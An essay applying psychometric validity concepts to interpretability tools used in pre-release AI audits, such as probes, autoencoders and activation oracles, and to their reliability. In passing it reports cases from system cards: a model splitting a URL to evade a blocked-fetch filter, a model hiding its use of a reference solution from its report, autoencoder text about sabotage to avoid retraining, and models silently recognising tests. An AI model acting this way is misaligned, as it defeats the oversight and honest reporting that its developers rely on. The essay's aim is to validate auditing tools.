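# Validating interpretability methods as instruments for auditing AI models

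## What interpretability methods read and what validity means

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic, using millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that an automatic training procedure sets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that people specify how such a model learns but not what it learns. Interpretability methods try to find out what it has learned by examining the model itself, and AI companies now use some of them in safety audits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes using one on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic,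 before its release. When a method's output can affect a decision about releasing a model, people need to know how far to trust the method. Psychologists have studied a similar question about intelligence and personality tests for seventy years, and their discipline, psychometrics, supplies most of the vocabulary for answering it.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a language model has a hidden goal. She runs an activation oracle, a second language model that answers questions about the first one's internal numbers, and it reports no sign of a hidden goal. How much this counts in the model's favour depends on how often the oracle finds secrets that are really there. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) measured this for one kind of secret, using 20 models built to play a guessing game in which the model hints at a secret word without saying it. The oracle produced the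 right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looks inside the model. This was a clear advance, but the oracle still missed about four times in five. If an auditor began at even odds that a secret existed, and her tool had that hit rate and never raised a false alarm, a negative result should lower her estimate only to about 44%. The oracle may be better or worse at finding hidden goals than secret words, and this test doesn't show which.

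### What the methods take in and give out

Most of the methods work on activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it keeps a long list of unlabeled numbers, called the residual stream, that all its layers read from and write to.

A saliency map shows how much each part of an input, such as each pixel in a photograph, matters to one of the network's outputs, such as its score for "dog". A common method computes the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes with each pixel's value. A bright patch over the dog's ears then suggests that the ears drive the score. The map doesn't show how the network represents and uses those pixels. Barez and colleagues write that different saliency methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

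A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from activations. The researcher trains it on activations from labelled examples, and it then gives a score for any new activation. In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers. Two true sentences produce (3, 1) and (2, 0), and two false ones produce (1, 2) and (0, 3). Subtracting the second number from the first gives 2 and 2 for the true sentences and −1 and −3 for the false ones, so the subtraction works as a truth probe. A new sentence at (4, 1) scores 3, which the standard logistic formula turns into a 95% probability of "true". Real probes do this with thousands of numbers. But the score does not show why the subtraction works. If the true sentences in the training set were also the short ones, the researcher may have built a length detector, and its output would look the same. A good score also does not show that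 the model uses the information. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations and observe how the model's behavior changes.

A circuit is a claim about which parts of a network do a particular job. Circuit analysis takes a model and a narrow task, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and produces a diagram of some of the model's components and the connections between them. Researchers test the diagram by switching a component off, or swapping in its activations from a different prompt, and checking whether the answer changes. According to Barez and colleagues, most current discovery methods explain the choice of one specific token, and the diagram may cover only part of the computation behind that choice. Behaviour that unfolds over a long conversation, as deception often does, is much harder to diagram.

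A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. Each d is a fixed direction called a feature, and nearly all the strengths f are zero for any one input. Training doesn't specify what the features mean, so a person or another model looks at the texts on which a feature is strongest and proposes a label, such as "flattery". The auditor therefore gets a set of numbers and someone's guess about what they mean. Many features may play no causal role in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also mention gaps in coverage that are hard to predict, which is a problem if the auditor's evidence is that no "deception" feature was active.

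An activation oracle takes in activations and a question in ordinary language, and answers in ordinary language. Karvonen and colleagues made theirs from copies of the models under study. They rescale the activation and add it to the copy's own activations at a placeholder in the prompt, next to a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They train the copy on about a million examples with known answers: yes-or-no classifications of texts, questions about a model's instructions, and predictions of the words just before or after a passage. The trained copy is meant to answer questions outside the training set too. It does so to a degree, but *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

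One remedy is to use a fixed question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked its oracle "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and compared how strongly the oracle favoured "evaluation" and "deployment". The paper put the question in both orders, in case the oracle leaned towards whichever word came last, and took activations from three fixed depths in the model. An interpretability method becomes an instrument in the psychometric sense only when it is combined with a fixed procedure of this kind, which turns its output into a score or finding.

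A natural-language autoencoder takes in an activation and, without being asked a question, returns a few short paragraphs describing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two language models together. A verbalizer turns the activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². Their systems score 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect recovery. This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers keep it readable by starting both models on text summaries and penalising drift. The descriptions do contain invented details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, a description may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

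The Jacobian lens converts an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how a small change in an activation at one layer shifts the final layer. The researchers average these tables over token positions and a thousand prompts, multiply the activation by the average, and convert the result into word scores with the model's own output step. When a model counted to five, the lens returned "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. The basic version only handles concepts that fit in a single token. The averaging is also open to question. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) observes that an average Jacobian has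 no reason to behave like any of the Jacobians averaged. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the reviewer whom Anthropic invited to comment distinguishes the space the lens identifies from the model's actual inner workspace, which that space is only hoped to approximate.

### How psychologists came to define validity

Each of these outputs is a picture, a number, a diagram or some words, not a hidden goal itself, and a person has to decide what it stands for. Psychological tests have the same problem. It hardly arises for an employer who gives applicants a block-moving test, because the employer only needs the scores to predict good work. Psychologists call an outside standard like job performance a criterion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) dealt with tests for which no fully trustworthy criterion exists. Such tests are meant to measure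 a construct, which is an attribute, such as anxiety, that psychologists postulate in people and expect to show in their scores. Nobody can observe a construct directly, but a psychologist can write down how it should behave, including which situations should raise it and which other traits should accompany it. Cronbach and Meehl called this web of expected relations a nomological network. In their account, validating a test meant checking its scores against the network, at least part of which had to involve observable facts.

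Their worked example is a test X whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation is enough to show that X predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety, since X might measure academic ambition instead. The psychologist therefore looks at other correlations. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with loss of mental efficiency under electric shock and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which would be odd if X measured ambition. Together, these results support the anxiety interpretation over the ambition one, though no single correlation establishes it.

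Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reason this way about whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested. They can't observe that suspicion directly, so they check whether their autoencoder's descriptions mention it more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often after they rewrite the tests to look realistic. Both predictions hold. But rewriting a prompt changes the text along with any suspicion, so the verbalizer could be picking up test-like text whether or not the model suspects a test. Ruling that out requires another strand of the network, in which test-like text and suspicion vary separately.

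Three other points in the 1955 paper bear on audits. First, people who use a construct have to share its network. If one psychologist means open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that a test measures it and convince the first that it does not. People could disagree in the same way about whether a tool measures "deception" in a language model. Second, validity is a matter of degree. Suppose a creativity test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, which creativity by definition excludes. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the consistent variation in scores reflects something other than creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that does require creativity, then, tentatively, at least 36% of the variation reflects creativity, which puts the true share between 36% and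 84%. Third, people can come to trust an instrument more than the standard they first checked it against. They first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot, and later trusted the readings over touch. An interpretability tool that is first trusted because it agrees with a model's visible behaviour could in principle come to be trusted over that behaviour, but, like the thermometer, it would need to give more regular results than the old standard and be backed by a theory of why it works.

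Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished reliability from validity in a way psychologists still use. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible, with a continuum in between. A reliable instrument can therefore be useless for its purpose. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, gives the example of hair length, which can be measured consistently but doesn't measure intelligence. On this view, when an activation oracle and a natural-language autoencoder agree about a model, their agreement is weaker evidence of validity than it seems. Both began as copies of that model and both read its activations, so their agreement is some way towards the reliability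 end of the continuum.

Campbell and Fiske also insisted that agreement, or convergent evidence, is only half of what is needed. A measure has to stay apart from measures of other things, which they called discriminant evidence. Their classic failure was a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, and with subtests of plain mental alertness at .29 to .48. Whatever they measured, it was not a separate social ability. A deception probe that scores fiction and role-play as highly as lying would fail in the same way, however well it did on lies. (The matrix in the paper's title is a table for checking both kinds of evidence at once.)

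By the 1980s psychologists had several kinds of validity and tended to treat them as interchangeable. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argued for a single kind, an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support what people conclude from a score and what they then do with it. Validity in this sense applies to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. The oracles, for example, were right 21% of the time on secret words but 59% of the time on another task, where a different model received coded instructions and had to hide them. No single number can therefore describe an oracle's validity for every use.

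Messick named two ways a score can go wrong. An instrument can be too narrow and miss part of its construct, as a deception probe would if the only false statements in its training data were about geography. It can also be too broad and respond to something extraneous, as a history exam does when its difficult prose lowers poor readers' scores. He thought both threats operate in every assessment. Michael Kane later recast Messick's judgement as an argument, a chain of inferences from score to decision, each of which critics can test.

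Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that this line of work had strayed from the question of what validity is. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations and consequences may be evidence of validity, or may matter for other reasons, but they do not constitute it. The length detector mistaken for a truth probe shows the appeal of this account, because its scores could correlate almost perfectly with truth on the researcher's data even though it measures length.

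The causal view is hard to satisfy when the attribute is "deception" or "reasoning". Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have such an attribute rather than behave as if it did, and that interpretability has so far found mechanisms mainly for narrow tasks such as addition or recalling facts about Paris. He thinks Messick and Kane say too little about what is being measured, and he prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks. Borsboom objects that few psychological terms have a network rich enough to fix their meaning. For audits, the choice may depend on the construct. When researchers have trained a secret word into a model, they can be confident it exists and can vary it to see whether the readings follow, so the causal test is the natural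 one. For deception in general, a network of expected relations is probably the most anyone can offer for now.

### The five kinds of evidence in the 2014 Standards

American testing bodies adopted a definition of validity close to Messick's. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint work of three professional associations, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. In a briefing on that edition, the National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS, 2015) explains that each use needs its own evidence. The Standards sort this evidence by source, and the right-hand column below applies the same categories to a probe for deception.

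| Source of evidence | For a school mathematics test | For a deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions cover the syllabus? | Do the examples cover the kinds of deception that matter? |
| Response processes | Do pupils do the mathematics, or spot cues in the wording? | Does the score follow the model's deceiving, or a surface feature of the text? |
| Internal structure | Do the items relate to one another as the theory predicts? | Do scores from different layers and different kinds of lie fit together as expected? |
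| Relations to other variables | Do scores go with later grades more than with reading speed? | Do scores agree with other measures of deception, separate it from role-play and predict later conduct? |
| Consequences | What happens to pupils whom the school places by score? | What happens when a developer releases a model because its score was low? |

Critics dispute the last row. A school can misuse a perfectly accurate score, and they say that calling the test less valid for that reason confuses measurement with policy. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) defends keeping interpretation and use together in the definition of validity. AERA, the educational research association among the three publishers, says the 2014 edition treats validity largely as the previous edition did but clarifies the role of consequences. The joint definition seems more useful for the auditor with the silent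 oracle, because her question was about a decision.

Psychologists do not always validate their measures as they advise. Schimmack complains that articles routinely call a measure valid on little evidence, sometimes offering evidence of reliability instead. He estimates from the few studies that use several methods that only about 30% to 50% of the variation in rating scales reflects the intended construct. Interpretability researchers who adopt psychology's terms could easily make the same unsupported claims of validity.

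### Where a model differs from a person taking a test

Some of the problems that slow psychological validation don't arise with language models. A person who takes the same test twice may remember it, be tired or have been coached in between. A researcher can restore a saved copy of a model, which has no memory of the earlier session, and run it again, or run a thousand copies that differ only in the prompt. Freiesleben notes that psychologists struggle to test the same participants on many constructs, which keeps their networks sparse, while giving the same model one more task takes little effort.

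Being able to edit a model is the larger advantage. Cronbach and Meehl held that retesting after a deliberate intervention is more powerful than simply retesting, and Messick thought that studying the processes behind a response directly was possibly the most illuminating evidence. Neither could do much of this with people. But a network's internal states can be inspected and changed, as Barez and colleagues say, so a researcher can remove a component and check whether the behaviour disappears. Researchers can also train a known secret into a model, which gives them the criterion that psychologists usually lack, at least for secrets they think of planting.

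Psychometric validation is also harder to apply to AI models because it relies on correlations across hundreds of people who vary in the trait, while an auditor often has only one model to judge. A probe that separates honest from deceptive answers within that model may not separate honest models from deceptive ones. The expected relations between traits also come largely from human psychology, and a model that lies well may not have the other traits that accompany lying in people.

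Retraining a model removes some of the benefit of being able to copy it. Barez and colleagues warn that if developers update a model after deployment, the evaluation describes an earlier snapshot, and the mechanism behind a behaviour may change even if the measured behaviour stays the same. A probe's interpretation therefore has to be validated again for each new version.

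## Stating the claim an audit is meant to support

Validity applies to a particular interpretation and use of a method's output, so validating an interpretability method starts with writing down the conclusion someone wants to draw from that output. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) give the example of a hiring system that accurately predicts how long employees stay in a job. An employer sees a low forecast for one applicant, takes it as a sign of poor diligence and turns the applicant down. The system's accuracy does not by itself justify applying a pattern found in other people to this applicant, treating a forecast as a judgement of character, or rejecting the applicant.

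Their favourable example is software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and leaves visible marks, and the software did well when tested against ophthalmologists' judgements of past cases. This evidence supports using the software to detect the disease in such photographs. A clinic needs further evidence before using it to decide referrals or treatment.

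### Four uses of an interpretability tool

An auditor might use a tool to suggest hypotheses, to confirm a fault she already suspects, to search for faults nobody has thought of, or to certify that a fault is absent. Each use requires more of the tool than the one before.

A tool that suggests hypotheses only has to point to something worth checking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the new model's abilities and safety tests, describes a lucky case. Anthropic ran probes for various emotions over transcripts from the model's training, and a probe for "feeling bored" flagged a coding task. The model had found the reference solution in the project's history, used it and left this out of its final report. The probe may not measure boredom at all, but it was useful because reviewers could read the transcript and see what the model had done, and a false lead would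 have wasted only some reading time.

To confirm a suspected fault, a tool must also rarely give the same result when the fault is absent. In another test, Mythos 5 had instructions not to access the internet directly, and a filter blocked its first attempt to fetch a page. Its written reasoning described the next step as checking whether the network was reachable, but its command split the web address into fragments that would evade the filter. A natural-language autoencoder described the activations at those fragments as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". The command alone gives good reason to suspect evasion. The description is further evidence that the model represented its action as evasion. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the autoencoder would produce such a description for a harmless program that joins pieces of text.

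Coverage becomes the main difficulty in a search for unknown faults. Anthropic ran its probes on every transcript for most of post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But the researchers chose the areas of concern beforehand, including dishonesty, emotions, awareness of being evaluated, and reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the way a task is scored. A fault outside the list would turn up only by luck, as one did with the boredom probe. Real faults can also be missed at each later stage, since an automated pipeline clustered and filtered the flagged transcripts before people read the most worrying ones. If the probes, the filter and the human readers each caught 80% of the real faults that reached them, about half of the faults would be found.

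Certifying that a fault is absent is the most demanding use of a tool, because the auditor needs to know how often the tool detects that kind of fault, in that kind of model, across the situations the model will meet. For example, Anthropic looked for "grader awareness" in Mythos 5, meaning signs that the model was taking account of how its training tasks would be graded. Natural-language autoencoders found many such signs in some coding tasks, and probes supported the finding, but sparse autoencoders could not measure grader awareness. The researchers suspect that the relevant features were missing or that their way of interpreting features was inadequate. An auditor who had only the sparse autoencoders might have concluded that the model showed no grader awareness.

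Evidence that a method works for a less demanding use therefore does not show that it works for a more demanding one. The activation oracle from the secret-word test could be a good source of leads, but nobody should certify a model because the oracle reported no problems.

### Kane's chain, from activations to a decision

In Kane's chain of inferences, an evaluator first scores an observed performance. The evaluator treats that score as an estimate of the expected score, the average the test-taker would get over all equivalent tests, then takes the expected score to reflect a construct and bases a decision on the construct. An auditor can stop at the score when looking only for leads, but needs the whole chain to certify a model.

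Suppose a developer wants to claim that its new model does not silently recognise tests. The claim matters because a model that recognises safety tests could behave well only during them. But the wording is too vague to check, because "recognise" might mean that the model's activations carry information about how test-like the text is, or that the model treats the situation as a test and acts accordingly. A checkable version would be that, in fewer than 1% of the conversations in the developer's safety audit, the model treats the situation as a test without saying so and this affects what it does.

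The developer also needs an instrument, and could adapt the procedure Anthropic used for grader awareness. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and used a natural-language autoencoder to describe the activation at each one. They then judged whether any description mentioned a grader. In a second pass, they gave a language model those descriptions, the surrounding text and a summary of the task, and used it to classify whether the transcript really showed unspoken awareness.

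The score can be wrong because the autoencoder reports a suspicion that isn't there or omits one that is, because the judge is too lenient, or because the 50 sampled tokens don't include any where the suspicion is present. If the suspicion is present at 1% of tokens, a random sample of 50 misses it with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, even if the autoencoder describes it correctly every time. At 5% of tokens, the chance of a miss falls to 8%. To reduce or detect these errors, the developer can sample more tokens, especially around the model's decisions, have people re-mark some transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts, and run the procedure on transcripts for which the right answer is already known.

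The auditor must next infer the expected score from the observed score. Suppose the procedure flags none of 300 transcripts. If those were a random sample of everything the audit could have produced, a true rate of 1% would still give no flags about 5% of the time, so 300 clean transcripts only just support the claim. Real audits often use many variations of a few scenarios, so their 300 transcripts provide less evidence than 300 randomly sampled ones. The audited model may also differ from the released one. Anthropic studied grader awareness in a different version of Mythos 5 from the one it released, and warns that the results could differ significantly. Fresh scenarios, repeated runs and a final run on the version the developer means to release would help.

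The inference to the construct is harder to repair with more data, and Mukundan and colleagues explain why. Let o be everything an auditor observes and z the hidden state. Any account of how they relate can be written as p(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o), and changing q leaves p(o), the distribution of observations, unchanged. Under one choice of q, the autoencoder's descriptions follow the model's recognition of a test, while under another they follow only test-like wording, which is the rival explanation for the results of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. An auditor cannot tell which is correct by collecting more descriptions of the same kind.

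Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts such as "The Assistant is writing code:" and on versions mentioning that a judge would grade the code. They then suppressed the resulting direction in activation space while the model worked. The model less often flagged minor choices as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct or announced that it was following the user's instructions. Its training reward for behaviour also fell. Anthropic found that other features of the training prompts influenced these habits too. The experiment is good evidence that something along that direction affects how the model presents its work, but weaker evidence that the autoencoder is right about any particular transcript. To support a claim of absence, the developer would also need cases where the model really did recognise that it was being graded, to learn how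 often the autoencoder fails to describe that recognition.

Even a well-supported claim about silent recognition would not settle whether to release the model. The model might recognise no tests but misbehave in a situation the audit never covered, or it might recognise most tests and behave the same anyway. Before release, the developer needs to know whether the model behaves similarly in the audit and in use, so it should compare the model's behaviour with and without the suspected recognition. It should also choose a threshold before seeing the results, taking account of the harm that misses and false alarms would do, and state it so that critics can test the inference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later Anthropic system card, complains that the company's borderline judgements about risk categories are "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them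 turn out well.

### What developers report before release

Anthropic's interpretability researchers studied evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind counts that work among the case studies that influenced his approach to interpretability. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their autoencoder's findings by using other interpretability techniques and varying the prompts.

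In the executive summary of the Mythos 5 system card (June 2026), Anthropic writes that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive as it takes them. Much later in the card, Anthropic cautions that it does not treat the autoencoder's descriptions as reliable readouts of the model's thoughts, because they can include invented material. It says that the descriptions alone show that the model associates its situation with certain concepts, not that it is reasoning about them or acting on them. Unless other evidence supports it, "aware" is a stronger word than this caution allows.

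Anthropic also hedges some claims more than others. In one simulated session, an investigator asked Mythos 5 whether it would consent to a kind of retraining. The model declined and said it would not resort to sabotage, while the autoencoder's descriptions included "weighing sabotage to avoid its own dissolution of awareness". Anthropic warns against taking this as the model's real stance, since a conversation about autonomy could have prompted the description, and adds that the model's behaviour showed no serious resistance. It hedges less about a task in which the model gave up an exhaustive search after a single tool call. The descriptions mentioned running out of tokens, although 2.43 million remained, and Anthropic suggests that this mistaken association partly caused the early stop. This causal conclusion rests on a description of the model's activations as it stopped.

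Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it had found with the probes, but it never used probe scores directly as a training signal. This protects the probes as instruments, because training a model to lower a probe's score could teach it to change its activations while keeping the behaviour the probe is meant to detect.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment which runs through a model's behaviour, and which nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way the current models were trained, and the alignment assessment. On each ground, it describes the danger as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Interpretability contributes to the alignment assessment, so it supports only part of the argument. Together, the four grounds can justify "very unlikely"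 if they would fail for different reasons. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which would weaken the alignment assessment and probably also the reassurance from earlier models that passed similar tests.

Ordinary observation of a model's behaviour can still count for more than any reading of its activations. In its *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing a series of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

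Anthropic scored its interpretability readings for Mythos 5.2, released in November. An investigator model with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the automated behavioural audit, and a judge model rates the transcript from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that the readings connect an internal state to a concrete choice the model made. For awareness of being tested, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures and the scale come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique by the forum writer cheema (2026). cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The scale does not supply that estimate, because a connection the judge sees between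 a description and a choice does not show what the model would have done otherwise.

Anthropic's interpretability team now intends to do more of this work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, that the team used to focus on fully explaining how networks work by breaking them into components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Its aims include detecting misaligned behaviour that models do not put into words and tracing the causes of past incidents. In the terms used above, these aims involve searching for faults and confirming them, not certifying that a model has none.

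Lindsey argues that the matter is urgent because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. This makes tools that read activations more necessary but also harder to validate, because written reasoning is one of the few things researchers can compare the readings with.

A year before Anthropic, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar turn in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it judged important for making advanced AI go well, and it planned to measure progress on proxy tasks with testable results. Success on a proxy task supports a claim about that task, but an auditor still has to argue that the result carries over to a release decision. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning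 of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. That finding is about a black-box method, since the monitor reads only the text a model produces.

### Proposals for making validity claims explicit

Some researchers want a standard form for interpretability claims. An unsigned online framework, Mechanistic Validity, covers claims that a certain component of a model carries out a certain computation. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* divides the evidence for such a claim as follows:

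| Type | Question |
|---|---|
| Construct | Is the thing claimed a coherent concept? |
| Measurement | Is the instrument trustworthy? |
| Internal | Does the evidence show that the component does the computation? |
| External | Does the finding hold beyond the conditions of the study? |
| Interpretive | Does the evidence justify the story told about the mechanism? |

A claim is only as strong as the weakest type of evidence for it. The possible verdicts, from weakest to strongest, are "proposed", "causally suggestive", "triangulated", "mechanistically supported" and "validated". A "validated" verdict requires all five types of evidence.

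The framework's page on the five types lists no published work in the top tier, but Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* lists two results as "validated (within scope)": an account of how a small network adds numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, and a theory of how networks pack many features into few dimensions. Both verdicts hold only for toy models, which may be what "within scope" means, although the official scale has no such tier. Sparse-autoencoder features and probes rank only as "proposed". That rank counts against anyone who presents a probe's reading as the model's reason for acting, but it need not count against a probe that only picks out transcripts for people to read, because that use does not assume that the model relies on what the probe detects. None of the five types deals with a decision, so they also leave out the last link in Kane's chain.

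Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, would rather have researchers work out standards together over time. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right but that their methods prevented a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, negative results and criticisms that do not fit in a paper. Experts would write guidelines based on practices that proved useful, such as running a method on a random model to see whether its results get worse. The system would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that readers could see what else is in doubt when one of them fails.

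They want the guidelines to stay minimal and open to revision, partly because passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. They also say nobody should rely on the system until it has been tested in practice. The system would suit published research better than a release audit, where the model and transcripts are usually private and the developer may have to decide before outsiders can replicate anything.

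Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case", which does extend to the decision. They designed it for AI systems that make judgements about people, but its form would suit a model audit. An institution states the claim it relies on, gives the supporting evidence and assumptions, and explains where the claim stops applying. It also sets out in advance what will happen if the evidence fails: a narrower use, more evidence, withdrawal of the claim, or a review of past decisions. If a developer claimed that its model does not silently recognise tests and then got a result like the 43% for Mythos 5.2, it would have to check how many of those cases were silent and withdraw the claim if many were. It could still argue that recognising tests does not hide serious misbehaviour, but it would need the measurement that cheema found missing.

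## Checking reliability and comparing against null results

A developer that has written down its claim can run two checks on its instrument before anyone knows the right answer about the model. In the first, the result should stay nearly the same when something irrelevant changes, such as a random seed or the wording of a question. In the second, the result should change a great deal when the researcher swaps in a model or a set of labels that cannot contain what the instrument is meant to detect. Psychologists do the first check routinely but can rarely do the second, because they can't recruit a person who has never learned anything. Interpretability researchers can do the second by running the instrument on a network with random weights.

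### Whether scores repeat

Few interpretability researchers have measured reliability the way psychologists do. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019) was an early attempt, and it studied the metrics that researchers use to grade saliency maps. Nobody knows which pixels matter to a network, so these metrics alter pixels and measure how the output changes. One metric replaces pixels in order of the importance the map assigns them and averages the fall in the network's confidence. Confidence should fall quickly when the most important pixels are replaced first, and slowly when the least important are. Another metric, called faithfulness, alters one pixel at a time and correlates each fall in confidence with that pixel's assigned importance.

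Tomsett and colleagues treated the network as the person taking the tests. Each saliency method was a test, which the metric scored, and each image was a rater who gave the whole set of tests and so produced a ranking of the methods. If the metric captures something stable about the methods, most images should rank them alike. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the disagreement among the images' rankings, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when every image gives the same ranking, about 0 when the rankings look random, and negative when the rankings disagree systematically. Repeating a test on the same image would add no information, because these methods always return the same map for the same network and image.

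The network was a small image classifier with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The researchers ran four saliency methods on all 10,000 test images, along with an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the network. They replaced pixels either with the dataset's average colour or with random colours, since earlier papers had used different replacements, rarely with an explanation.

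Alpha was highest, at 0.48, when the 100 most important pixels were replaced with the average colour. Part of that agreement came from the edge detector ranking consistently low across images. Alpha fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, and to 0.13 when random colours also replaced the average colour. For faithfulness, alpha ranged from 0.04 to 0.18. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. These alphas mean that rankings differed between images 52% as much as expected by chance in the best case and 96% as much in the worst.

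Averaging over 10,000 images hid the problem, because the average scores had very narrow confidence intervals. The averages also depended on arbitrary choices. One method ranked first when pixels were replaced with the average colour, and another when they were replaced with random colours. Replacing the least important pixels first roughly reversed the ranking and put the edge detector among the best. An average also gives little assurance to an auditor who wants to explain a single decision.

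Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one task, and they present the result as an illustration of what can go wrong. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, repeated the analysis with different metrics and got better results. They combined four photographs into a mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes, and scored each saliency map by how much of its evidence fell on the right photographs. On 10,000 mosaics covering ImageNet's 1,000 classes, alpha was between 0.49 and 0.85 for methods that mark evidence both for and against a class. It was usually higher for one network than for the other, and higher when the classes were easy to tell apart, so reliability has to be measured for each model and dataset. Fresz and colleagues also point out that a map marking a single pixel could get a perfect score, so even a consistent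 metric may reward a useless explanation.

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on the random seed that sets its starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the seed. In one example, with 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. An older design was more stable than the currently popular one. They conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2026, likewise states in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. An auditor who finds no active "deception" feature in one autoencoder should check several others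 before drawing a conclusion.

### How unreliability limits validation

Low reliability also weakens every later test, because it limits how strongly an instrument can correlate with anything else. Psychologists think of a score as a consistent part plus random error, and define reliability as the consistent part's share of the variance. If the errors in two measures X and Y are independent, then

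observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

The observed correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, because the true correlation cannot exceed 1. For example, if a deception probe has a reliability of 0.5 and human ratings of the same transcripts have a reliability of 0.8, the two can correlate at most √0.4, or about 0.63, even if both measure the same thing.

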